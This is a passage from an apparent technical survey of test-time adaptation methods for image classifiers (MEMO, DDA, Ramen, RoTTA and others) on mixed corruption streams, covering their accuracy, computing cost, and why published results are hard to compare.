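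The altered copies matter more for some networks than for others. On ImageNet-C, MEMO reduced a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 69.9%. Just blending the image's own statistics into the batch normalization layers lowered the error to 71.4%, and entropy minimization on the unaltered image brought it to 70.4%, so the copies contributed only half a point. For a small transformer designed for robustness, the error fell from 49.4% to 40.6% with the copies but only to 47.9% without them.

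MEMO also depends on the reset. In preliminary tests, Zhang and colleagues let the updates accumulate, and the model tended to collapse.

### Cleaning the image

DDA, short for diffusion-driven adaptation, leaves the classifier unchanged and alters the image instead. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, use a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. They train it on the source images before deployment, so it tends to produce pictures that resemble them. For each test image $x_0$, DDA does the following:

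1. It adds Gaussian noise, which hides part of the corruption.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise step by step.
3. After each step, a correction pulls the picture's coarse structure back toward that of the test image.
4. The classifier predicts probabilities for the original and the cleaned image, and DDA averages them.

The correction in the third step is

$$x_{t-1} = \hat x_{t-1} - w\,\nabla_{x_t}\left\|\phi(x_0)-\phi(\hat x_0)\right\|_2$$

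where $\hat x_{t-1}$ is the diffusion model's proposal, $\hat x_0$ is its current estimate of the finished picture, and $w$ sets the strength of the correction. The function $\phi$ shrinks a picture and enlarges it again, which removes fine detail. Without this correction, adding a lot of noise would erase the subject, and adding only a little would leave the corruption in place. The averaging is a safeguard for images that the diffusion model makes harder to recognize.

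The correction and the averaging seem to be essential. DDA raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 18.7% to 29.7%, while DiffPure, an earlier method that uses the same diffusion model without either addition, lowered it to 16.8%.

### Accuracy and computing time

MEMO and DDA base each prediction on one image and some random draws, so the order of the stream can't affect their accuracy. In tests by Niu and colleagues at severity 5, each method's average accuracy was the same on the mixed stream as on separate corruptions with one image per batch. The table gives their accuracies on the mixed stream and the time to process 50,000 images, measured with the group-normalized ResNet-50 on one V100 graphics card.

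| Method | ResNet-50, severity 5 | ResNet-50, severity 3 | Transformer, severity 5 | Transformer, severity 3 | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 30.6% | 54.0% | 29.9% | 53.8% | not given |
| MEMO | 31.2% | 54.5% | 39.1% | 62.1% | 55,980 s (15.6 hours) |
| DDA | 35.1% | 52.3% | 36.1% | 53.2% | 146,220 s (40.6 hours) |
| Tent | 13.4% | 33.1% | 16.5% | 70.2% | 110 s |

MEMO and DDA both avoid Tent's collapse, but on the transformer at severity 3, where Tent doesn't collapse, Tent beats MEMO by 8.1 points and DDA by 17.0. Niu and colleagues explain that a method can't use knowledge from earlier images if it resets for every image.

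DDA's effect varies widely between corruptions. With the group-normalized ResNet-50, it gains 24.1 points on the three kinds of noise and loses half a point on average on the other 12. Accuracy on fog falls from 33.6% to 13.7%, probably because fog changes the coarse structure of a picture, which DDA's correction preserves. At severity 3, DDA does worse than the source model on both networks.

MEMO takes about 500 times as long as Tent, and DDA about 1,300 times. At these speeds, the full mixed stream of 750,000 images would take MEMO almost 10 days and DDA 25 days. A server receiving 500 roadside pictures per second would need about 560 graphics cards to run MEMO. MEMO is faster with fewer copies of each image. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.97 seconds per image with 64 copies and 0.10 seconds with four, and four or eight copies still gave a substantial gain on ImageNet-R.

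*Turn Down the Noise* (Raman, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) combines a diffusion model with lasting updates to the classifier. On CIFAR-10-C, this method performed an average of 18% better than the best approach that only cleans images. But because its updates last, it loses the protection of a reset.

### How CLIP classifies an image

Ramen resets the model for every image but keeps information from earlier images. It is designed for CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which were trained on a large collection of captioned images to give matching images and texts similar vectors, called embeddings.

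To classify an image, CLIP needs only the names of the possible classes. The text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into an embedding $t_c$ for each class $c$, and the image encoder turns the picture into an embedding $z$. All embeddings have length 1, so the product $z^\top t_c$ is their cosine similarity. The class probabilities are

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s\,z^\top t_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s\,z^\top t_{c'}}}$$

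where $s$ is a learned scale. With two classes, similarities of 0.27 and 0.25 and a scale of 100, the scores differ by 2, so the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. CLIP can classify images this way without any training on the particular set of classes, which is called zero-shot classification. Averaging the embeddings of several phrases for each class usually improves accuracy.

These probabilities have an entropy like any others, so Tent and similar methods can adapt the normalization layers of CLIP's image encoder.

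### How Ramen builds a batch for each image

*Ramen* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives every test image its own temporary version of the model. It adapts this version to a support set of earlier images, chosen to have corruption similar to the new image's and a balanced mix of predicted classes.

Ramen stores earlier images in one queue per class. The zero-shot prediction determines which queue an image enters, and when a queue is full, its oldest entry leaves. Each entry consists of the image's embedding $z_j$ and a gradient $g_j$, which is the derivative of its entropy with respect to the scales and offsets of the normalization layers. For a new image $i$, Ramen does the following:

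1. It computes the embedding, predicted class and gradient with the source weights.
2. It adds the embedding and the gradient to the queue for the predicted class.
3. It takes from every queue the $k$ entries whose embeddings are most similar to $z_i$.
4. It adds up their gradients with weights $\alpha_{ij}$ and makes one update.
5. It classifies the image with the updated model, then restores the source weights.

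Taking the same number of entries from each queue balances the classes. Similarity selects for corruption because CLIP's embeddings also reflect how a picture looks, not only what it shows. The weights are

$$\alpha_{ij} = e^{-H(x_j)}\,e^{-\beta\|z_i-z_j\|_2}$$

so confident predictions and similar images count more. Suppose that one stored image has an entropy of 0.2 and a distance of 0.4 from the new image, and another has an entropy of 1.0 and a distance of 0.6. With $\beta = 5$, the first counts $e^{0.8+1.0} = 6.0$ times as much as the second.

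The update uses SignSGD, which moves every parameter by the same amount, here 0.01, and takes only the direction from the gradient:

$$w_i = w - 0.01\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,g_j\Big)$$

The weights therefore don't have to sum to 1, since multiplying them all by a positive number leaves the signs unchanged.

| Dataset | Classes | Capacity of each queue | Entries taken per queue | Support set |
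|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 7,500 | 50 | 500 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 100 | 750 | 5 | 500 |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 75 | 1 | 1,000 |
| DomainNet | 345 | 300 | 10 | 3,450 |

### Why Ramen can reuse gradients

Computing the gradients of 500 stored images again for every new image would be very slow. Ramen avoids this because the loss on the support set is a weighted sum of the losses on its images, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives:

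$$\nabla_w \sum_j \alpha_{ij} H(x_j; w) = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\nabla_w H(x_j; w) = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,g_j$$

Resetting the weights keeps the stored gradients valid, because each $g_j$ is computed at the source weights $w$ and every update starts from $w$. In Tent, the weights change after each batch, so a gradient stored earlier would no longer match the current weights.

The equation also requires the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ to be treated as constants, although they depend on the model through the entropy. An image's entropy must not depend on the rest of its batch, a condition that layer normalization meets. Finally, the loss must be a sum over images. This excludes terms such as SAR2's inequity, which depends on averaged features.

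On the 150,000 images of CIFAR-100-C, Ramen took 14 minutes and 8 seconds with stored gradients. Without them, it would have the same accuracy but take 115 hours and 42 minutes, about 490 times as long. Tent took 9 minutes and 27 seconds, and CLIP without adaptation took 5 minutes and 27 seconds.

### What the theorem explains

Bao and colleagues support their selection rules with a theorem about two classes, a single normalization layer and one step of gradient descent. Let $v_h$ be the normalized value of feature $h$, $w_h$ its scale, which starts at 1, and $\Delta_h$ the difference between the two text embeddings in that feature. If the features are uncorrelated, a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

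$$w_h = 1 + \eta\,\Delta_h^2\,M_h, \qquad M_h = \text{average of } p_0\,p_1\,v_h^2 \text{ over the support set}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are an image's class probabilities. All scales grow, but the prediction depends on their relative sizes, so features with above-average growth gain influence.

Bao and colleagues interpret $M_h$ as a measure of how much a feature varies across the support set. A feature that responds to an animal's shape varies when the images show different animals, so entropy minimization strengthens it, which helps classification. In a mixed support set, a feature that responds to fog also varies because only some images are foggy. Entropy minimization can then strengthen the fog feature too, although fog carries no information about the class. If all the images are foggy, that feature is nearly constant and should lose influence.

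The simplified formula doesn't fully support this reading, because $M_h$ averages squares without subtracting the mean. Suppose a feature is +2 on every foggy image and −2 on every noisy one. Its variance is 4 in an even mixture and 0 among foggy images alone, but its average square is 4 in both, so selecting foggy images would not reduce $M_h$.

The theorem's general formula, which allows correlated features, rescues the argument if the predictions are balanced. For a feature with the constant value $c$, the growth of the scale is

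$$\eta\,\Delta_h\,c \times \text{average of } p_0\,p_1\,(l_1-l_0)$$

where $l_0$ and $l_1$ are the scores of the two classes. When the images lean equally toward both classes, the average is close to zero and the scale hardly changes. In a mixture, the foggy images could lean toward one class and the noisy ones toward the other. The predictions would then balance overall, yet the fog feature could still grow. The support set therefore needs both a single corruption and balanced predictions.

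The experiments also use a different update from the theorem, SignSGD, which moves every scale by the same amount. If the features were uncorrelated, all scales would grow equally and no feature would gain influence. The theorem gives a reason for the selection rules, but it doesn't predict the gains measured with SignSGD.

### Results on four mixtures

Bao and colleagues compared Ramen with Tent, SAR and several other methods, including NOTE and RoTTA, which adapt to stored images with balanced predicted classes. Of the four datasets, DomainNet contains clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches, and the other three mix the usual 15 corruptions. Every adaptation method in the table starts from CLIP with seven phrases per class.

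| Method | CIFAR-10-C, ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-100-C, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-C, ViT-L/14 | DomainNet, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one phrase | 59.0% | 35.8% | 39.6% | 54.0% |
| CLIP, seven phrases | 61.3% | 37.1% | 41.6% | 55.6% |
| Tent | 66.9% | 41.2% | 46.7% | 55.7% |
| SAR | 69.1% | 42.7% | 46.6% | 56.2% |
| NOTE | 67.1% | 41.4% | 46.6% | 56.5% |
| RoTTA | 71.4% | 41.1% | 45.4% | 56.2% |
| Ramen | 72.7% | 46.1% | 49.2% | 57.1% |

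Ramen has the highest average accuracy on all four datasets. It leads the next best method by 3.4 points on CIFAR-100-C, 2.5 on ImageNet-C, 1.3 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.6 on DomainNet. On ImageNet-C, it is the most accurate method on each of the 15 corruptions. Bao and colleagues report a gain of 10.3 points over CLIP on CIFAR-100-C, but 1.3 of those points come from using seven phrases.

Selecting images by similarity works, though far from perfectly. On CIFAR-100-C, 40.9% of the retrieved images had the same corruption as the new image, compared with 6.7% for random selection. Selection by similarity reached 44.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 38.0% on ImageNet-C. The other images it retrieved often had a related corruption, such as shot noise when the new image had Gaussian noise.

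In ablation tests, replacing the most similar entries with random ones from the same queues reduced accuracy mainly on mixed streams. Replacing the class queues with a single queue reduced accuracy on both single and mixed domains. These results fit the purpose of each rule, since similarity should matter only when there are several corruptions to separate.

The weights improve accuracy less than the selection does. On CIFAR-100-C, entropy minimization without Ramen reached 40.1%, and Ramen with equal weights reached 43.9%. Weighting by either entropy or similarity alone gave 45.2%, and weighting by both gave 46.1%.

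### Memory banks that balance only the classes

NOTE and RoTTA also store earlier images, but they don't account for corruption type, and their updates carry over from one image to the next. Like UnMix-TNS, both are designed for streams whose classes are correlated in time. NOTE, from 2022, keeps a sample of earlier images balanced across predicted classes and adjusts batch normalization to individual images.

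Yuan, Xie and Li (2023), in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, developed RoTTA for streams in which the domain also changes over time. Its memory bank divides a capacity of $\mathcal N$ images equally among the $C$ classes. When it has to discard an image, it prefers one that is old or uncertain, according to the score

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-A/\mathcal N}} + \frac{H}{\ln C}$$

where $A$ is the image's age and $H$ the entropy of its prediction. A new image with a certain prediction scores 0.5. With age the first term approaches 1, while the second ranges from 0 to 1, so uncertainty can add twice as much to the score as age. RoTTA trains a student network on the bank and lets a teacher network follow it slowly, as in CoTTA. Older images count less in the training loss. In batch normalization layers, it replaces batch statistics with a running average over the stored images.

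*BP-TTA* (2026) criticizes RoTTA for taking its training batches only from memory, because those batches lag behind when domains change often. This problem doesn't arise in a fully mixed stream. Its composition stays the same, so older images represent it as well as new ones do.

That may help explain RoTTA's 71.4% on CIFAR-10-C, only 1.3 points below Ramen. Ramen's lead comes entirely from the three kinds of noise, where it averages 60.1% and RoTTA 53.6%. On the other 12 corruptions, both average 75.8%, so balanced classes and slow updates can be as effective there as selecting images by similarity. But RoTTA falls slightly below Tent on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, possibly because a small bank can't hold a balanced sample of 100 or 1,000 classes.

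Before Ramen, *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) already kept a first-in, first-out queue for each class, but it trains on random batches from these queues. Ramen adds the search for similar images and the separate update for each test image.

### Empty queues, many classes and stored user data

Ramen's queues are empty when the stream begins, so the first image's support set contains only that image. In the MEMO experiments, entropy minimization on one unaltered image helped very little. SignSGD makes the first update as large as any later one, even if the evidence for it is weak. On CIFAR-100-C, at least 7,500 images have to arrive before every queue can supply five images with the right corruption. On ImageNet-C, at least 15,000 have to arrive before every queue can supply even one. Bao and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for this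 early period.

With 500 roadside cameras, 15,000 pictures would arrive in 30 seconds, but most would show vehicles and roads. The queues for many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would stay empty or contain only mistaken predictions, so the support set would no longer be balanced.

Storage is another constraint. With ViT-B/16, each entry contains 512 numbers for the embedding and 39,936 for the gradient. At two bytes per number, 75,000 entries take 5,785 MiB. Ramen used 14,526 MiB of graphics memory in total, about twice as much as plain entropy minimization. Moving the gradients to the computer's main memory reduced this to 8,724 MiB but increased the running time from 14 to 47 minutes. Bao and colleagues found that reducing the queue capacity from 750 to 300 lowered accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-100-C.

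Smaller queues are riskier with many classes. If 15,000 classes shared 75,000 entries, each queue would hold five images. With 15 equally common corruptions, about 71% of full queues would have no foggy image. Ramen would then have to fill most of a foggy image's support set with images that have other corruptions.

The memory also retains information about users' images. Ramen stores embeddings rather than the images themselves, but an embedding describes an image well enough to classify it, and one user's entries can affect the predictions for another's images. Because Ramen resets the model for each image, deleting an entry removes its influence on all later predictions. Undoing one image's effect is harder with Tent, since later updates build on it.

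The small gain on DomainNet suggests that the updates are limited. Retrieval worked well, with 47.8% of the support images coming from the right domain, compared with 16.7% by chance. But Ramen gained only 1.5 points over CLIP with seven phrases, and almost half of that came from the quick drawings, where accuracy rose from 13.3% to 17.6%. It gained 0.1 points on photographs. No other method did better on average, so changing scales and offsets to lower entropy may help less with differences in artistic style than with noise or blur.

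## Why published accuracies are hard to compare

On mixed ImageNet-C, Ramen reaches 49.2% accuracy, SAR2 61.2% and MoETTA 67.2%. These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because each started from different pretrained weights. Even with the same architecture and the same 750,000 images, a method can improve accuracy in one test but not in another.

### Two tests of the same transformer

In 2025, Niu et al. and Fan et al. both tested a base-size vision transformer on the mixture of 15 corruptions at severity 5, with batches of 64. The table lists the four methods that both groups ran, plus each group's new method.

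| Method | Accuracy, Niu and colleagues | Gain | Accuracy, Fan and colleagues | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 29.9% | | 55.5% | |
| Tent | 16.5% | −13.4 | 63.2% | +7.7 |
| EATA | 55.7% | +25.8 | 64.3% | +8.8 |
| SAR | 57.1% | +27.2 | 60.8% | +5.2 |
| DeYO | 59.4% | +29.5 | 64.0% | +8.5 |
| SAR2 | 61.2% | +31.3 | not run | |
| MoETTA | not run | | 67.2% | +11.7 |

Of the four methods included in both tests, SAR comes second in one, 40.6 points ahead of Tent, and last in the other, 2.4 points behind Tent.

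Within a single paper, methods always rank the same by final accuracy as by gain over the source model, because they all start from the same model. Across papers, the two rankings can be opposite. Tent's final accuracy of 63.2% is higher than SAR2's 61.2%, but SAR2's gain is four times as large. Neither comparison shows which method is better, because good starting weights may account for a high final accuracy, and poor ones may account for a large gain.

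A strong source model also leaves less room for improvement. A gain of 27.2 points in the test by Fan and colleagues would have brought SAR to 82.7% on severely corrupted images, close to the same network's accuracy of about 85% on clean images. The gains still differ when measured as a share of the source model's errors, since SAR removes 39% of the errors in one test and 12% in the other.

### Which weights and settings differed

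Fan and colleagues took their weights from timm, a public library of pretrained vision models. They released the file but did not name the checkpoint in the paper, and they note that its accuracy differs considerably from that of the weights in earlier studies. Niu and colleagues describe theirs in the main text as a ViT-Base from torchvision or timm, which doesn't identify the weights because developers have trained this architecture many times, on different images and with different methods. *FOZO* (2026), which introduces a method that adapts without backward passes, also identifies its source model only as a ViT-Base from timm. Other groups' base-size transformers start at 31.6% (Jung and colleagues) and 39.8% (Marsden and colleagues) at severity 5.

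The SAR results are a nearly controlled comparison of the two checkpoints, because both groups used the same entropy threshold, perturbation radius, momentum and batch size. Niu and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.001, and Fan and colleagues tried that rate in their search, where SAR reached 60.6%. With these settings equal, SAR gains 27.2 points with one set of weights and 5.1 with the other. The weights, or the way each group prepared images for them, seem to cause nearly all of the difference.

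Image preparation may also affect published accuracies. Before adaptation, the transformer used by Niu and colleagues classified only 54.7% of brightened images correctly, compared with 69.2% for their group-normalized ResNet-50, although brightness is the easiest corruption for both. Adapting with Tent raised the transformer's accuracy to 76.1%. One possible explanation is that the test scaled pixel values differently from the pretraining, which would distort every image in the same way. The new scales and offsets that Tent learns could largely undo such a distortion, in which case part of the gain would have nothing to do with the corruptions.

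Tent's accuracy also depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.001, it ended 1.9 points below the source model's, even with the weights of Fan and colleagues. Researchers who tried only that rate would have reported that Tent lowers accuracy on this network too.

### Tuning with and without labels

Fan and colleagues chose each competing method's learning rate by its accuracy on the test mixture, which requires the test labels. This is fairer to those methods than taking hyperparameters from the original papers, as *FOZO* does, because those were chosen for other model weights. But an operator has no test labels, so the accuracies are closer to an upper limit than to what a deployed system would achieve.

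Fan and colleagues also tuned the methods unevenly. They tried three learning rates for Tent and four for DeYO, but 11 for SAR and 12 for MGTTA, so a finer search might have improved Tent or DeYO. They changed MoETTA's number of experts and the weight of its balancing loss between the classical mixture and potpourri, but they report searching the competing methods' settings only on the classical mixture. Some of MoETTA's lead on potpourri may therefore come from better-suited settings.

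Reporting accuracy only at a method's best learning rate doesn't show how much the method depends on that rate. SAR's accuracy stayed between 60.4% and 60.8% while its learning rate varied by a factor of six. DeYO's best accuracy is 3.2 points higher than SAR's, but at SAR's best learning rate, DeYO is far less accurate than the source model. An operator who can't tune the learning rate might reasonably prefer SAR.

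Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, measured the same dependence on learning rate for two methods that adjust the text side of CLIP. The accuracy of TPT, which learns extra tokens for the text prompt, varied by 5.3 points between the best and worst learning rates. The accuracy of TPS, which shifts the text embedding of each class, varied by 7.1 points. Huang, Chen and colleagues call tuning for each task unrealistic.

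Using entropy instead of labels to choose the learning rate is risky, because the run with the lowest final entropy could be a collapsed model, whose entropy is close to zero. This risk exists even though Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between a batch's entropy and its accuracy.

A better way is to tune on corruptions that the test doesn't contain, such as the four extra ImageNet-C types. For a mixed test, the experimenter could shuffle these types into a stream as long as the test stream, choose the settings on it, and then run the test once. Operators can do the same by corrupting their own labeled images. The settings may still transfer poorly if the real degradation looks very different from the corruptions used for tuning.

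### Severity, batch size and copied thresholds

The choice of corruption severity alone can make a reported gain several times larger or smaller. When Guha Majumdar and Saha adapted to single corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, Tent gained 4.0 points at severity 1, 12.6 at severity 3 and 24.9 at severity 5.

Batch size can determine whether a method works. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (Jang and Chung, 2024) tested Tent on the same dataset at severity 5, using a batch-normalized ResNet-26 with a source accuracy of 71.7%. Tent reached 86.3% with batches of 200, 75.7% with batches of 32 and 19.7% with batches of four. Replacing only the normalization statistics still gave 71.5% with batches of four, so Tent's updates caused most of the drop. Tent also makes 50 times as many updates with batches of four as with batches of 200.

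A setting copied from another dataset can turn a method off. EATA's limit on the cosine similarity between a prediction $p$ and the running average of earlier ones is an example. Suppose that this average gives each of $C$ classes the same probability. The similarity is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{C}\,\|p\|} \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{C}}$$

because the length of a probability vector is at most 1. With 1,000 classes the lowest possible value is 0.032, so confident predictions can pass the limit of 0.05 that Fan and colleagues used on ImageNet. With ten classes the lowest value is 0.316. Guha Majumdar and Saha used the same limit of 0.05 on CIFAR-10-C, where it would reject nearly every image after the first batch.

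In their experiments, EATA differed from simply replacing the statistics by only 0.09 points on average. They conclude that filtering can restrict adaptation, and this limit is probably the reason. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how EATA performs on ten classes with a suitable limit.

### Extra data and random order

Methods compared in the same table may have used different data. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, MoETTA used only the test stream, while EATA and MGTTA also used other images. Extra images can overlap with the test data. Guha Majumdar and Saha used 4,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images to estimate which of EATA's parameters to protect, and CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted copies of those images. The overlap probably had little effect in this case, because EATA barely updated the model.

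Averages over a few random orders can also be imprecise. With ConvNeXt on the classical mixture, SAR averaged 61.7% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.65 points. A 95% confidence interval for the mean is

$$61.7 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{2.65}{\sqrt{3}} = 61.7 \pm 6.6$$

where 4.30 is the factor for three runs. This interval includes both EATA's 64.5% and MoETTA's 67.4%. With ViT-B/16, SAR's standard deviation was only 0.04 points, so the same three seeds give a precise estimate. Neither interval covers the uncertainty from choosing a different checkpoint.

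### What an average can hide

Two methods with the same average accuracy can suit very different uses. Suppose a source model classifies 50% of images correctly under each of 15 corruptions, and two invented methods, A and B, change its accuracy as follows.

| Corruption | Source model | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 50% | 54% | 26% |
| Each of the other 14 | 50% | 54% | 56% |
| Average over the 15 types | 50% | 54% | 54% |

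If a share $w$ of the roadside server's pictures shows fog, method B's accuracy is $56 - 30w$ percent. B beats method A when fewer than one picture in 15 is foggy, and does worse than no adaptation when more than one in five is. If half the pictures were foggy, B would reach 41% and A 54%.

The ranking of methods can also depend on how accuracy is averaged. If fog makes up 1% of a test stream, pooling all images gives method B an accuracy of 55.7% and method A 54%, while averaging the accuracies for each corruption type still gives both 54%.

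Similar losses occur in published results. Niu and colleagues adapted a transformer to each corruption separately, with images sorted by class. EATA raised the transformer's average accuracy from 29.9% to 49.9%, but lowered its accuracy on low-contrast images from 43.9% to 21.7%.

### When classes are correlated in time

A mixed stream shuffles the classes as well as the corruptions, but a camera beside a bus lane may send many consecutive pictures of buses.

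Jang and Chung tested correlated classes on CIFAR-10-C with all 15 corruptions mixed. They drew the images using a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that sum to 1, with a concentration parameter of 0.1, which is low enough to make the proportions very uneven. If a batch's ten class proportions come from this distribution, two of its images share a class with probability 0.55, compared with 0.10 when the classes are balanced.

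| Method | Classes shuffled | Classes correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| New statistics only | 75.7% | 20.4% |
| New statistics with DART | 75.8% | 81.5% |
| ROID | 80.3% | 12.9% |
| ROID with DART | 80.4% | 63.8% |

The accuracy of ROID, the best method on the shuffled stream, falls almost to the 10% expected from guessing. This is a drop of 67.4 percentage points, or 84% of its accuracy, though Jang and Chung report it as 67.4%. The improvements they report for DART, 50.9% with ROID and 61.1% with new statistics, are also in percentage points.

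Recomputing the normalization statistics on test batches causes a similar failure even when the weights stay fixed. If most images in a batch show buses, the batch mean is close to the activations of a typical bus, and subtracting it removes much of what distinguishes a bus from other classes. Jang and Chung found that the most frequent classes lose the most accuracy, mainly because their images are mistaken for similar classes, such as cats for dogs. The pattern was much the same for every type of corruption.

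Because the errors follow a pattern, DART can learn to correct them before deployment. It trains a small network on labeled source images, arranged in batches with many different class proportions. This network receives the average prediction of a batch and a measure of how far its predictions are from uniform. It returns a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$, which change the classifier's scores $f(x)$ to

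$$f(x)\,W + b$$

The correction works on the mixture without needing corrupted images for training. With new statistics, DART is more accurate on correlated classes than on shuffled ones, probably because the average prediction indicates which classes are common in the batch. It improves ROID but still leaves it 7.9 points below the source model.

ROID's failure here doesn't carry over to networks without batch normalization. When Niu and colleagues sorted images by class within single corruptions, ROID raised the accuracy of their layer-normalized transformer from 29.9% to 54.8%. Huang and colleagues found that most methods for CLIP were fairly stable on streams with correlated classes, though accuracy mostly stayed close to that of unadapted CLIP. MOON, a method that uses the class structure of each batch, reached 71.0% when classes arrived one after another. Correlated classes can therefore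 make a test harder or easier, depending on the method and the network.

### Accuracy at a fixed input rate

Ordinary benchmarks wait for a method to finish before they supply the next batch. In a test with a fixed input rate, images keep arriving, and a slow method misses those that arrive while it is busy. If a method needs $r$ times the interval between images, it processes a share $1/r$ of them. When a second device classifies the missed images with the source model, the total accuracy is

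$$\frac{1}{r}A + \left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)A_0$$

where $A$ is the method's accuracy and $A_0$ that of the source model. If nobody classifies the missed images and they count as errors, the second term disappears.

The table applies this calculation to the accuracies and running times that Fan and colleagues measured on potpourri+. It assumes that images arrive as fast as the unadapted ViT-B/16 can process them, and that a method adapts equally well with fewer images.

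| Method | Relative time | Accuracy without a time limit | Source model classifies missed images | Missed images count as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 1.00 | 55.9% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| Tent | 2.26 | 62.3% | 58.7% | 27.6% |
| MGTTA | 2.27 | 64.4% | 59.6% | 28.3% |
| EATA | 2.39 | 63.2% | 59.0% | 26.4% |
| MoETTA | 2.47 | 66.2% | 60.1% | 26.8% |
| SAR | 4.40 | 60.0% | 56.8% | 13.6% |
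| CoTTA | 7.98 | 59.3% | 56.3% | 7.4% |

If the source model classifies the images a method misses, MoETTA still leads, but its gain shrinks from 10.2 points to 4.1. If missed images count as errors, MGTTA and Tent overtake MoETTA, and the unadapted model beats every method by a wide margin. All the methods except CoTTA would keep up at less than a quarter of this input rate, so these results are meaningful only when reported with the input rate and hardware.

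Slower methods lose almost all of their benefit when images arrive much faster than the methods can process them. DiffTPT adapts CLIP to each image using extra views from a diffusion model, which took 21 seconds per image in tests by Huang and colleagues. It gained 1.9 points on average over four natural variants of ImageNet. If one image arrived per second, DiffTPT would process about one in 21, and using CLIP without adaptation for the rest would shrink the gain to 0.09 points.

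### What a paper has to report

To reproduce a mixed result, another group needs the following information:

- the exact checkpoint, with the library version and the name or file of the weights, and the resizing, cropping and pixel scaling of the images
- the source model's accuracy on clean images and on the test stream
- the datasets and severities, the number of images from each domain, the order of the classes and the random seeds
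- the batch size, whether each prediction comes before or after the update, and whether other images in the batch can affect it
- the parameters that change, the optimizer, the learning rate, every threshold and the rule for resets
- the data and labels used for tuning, and all the settings tried for each method, including the new one
- any images used besides the test stream, whether they had labels, and whether they overlap with the test photographs
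- the code used for competing methods, with any changes to it
- the accuracy on each corruption before and after adaptation, the way of averaging, and the variation between runs, with differences given in percentage points
- the running time, memory use and hardware, and for a test with a time limit, the input rate and the treatment of missed images
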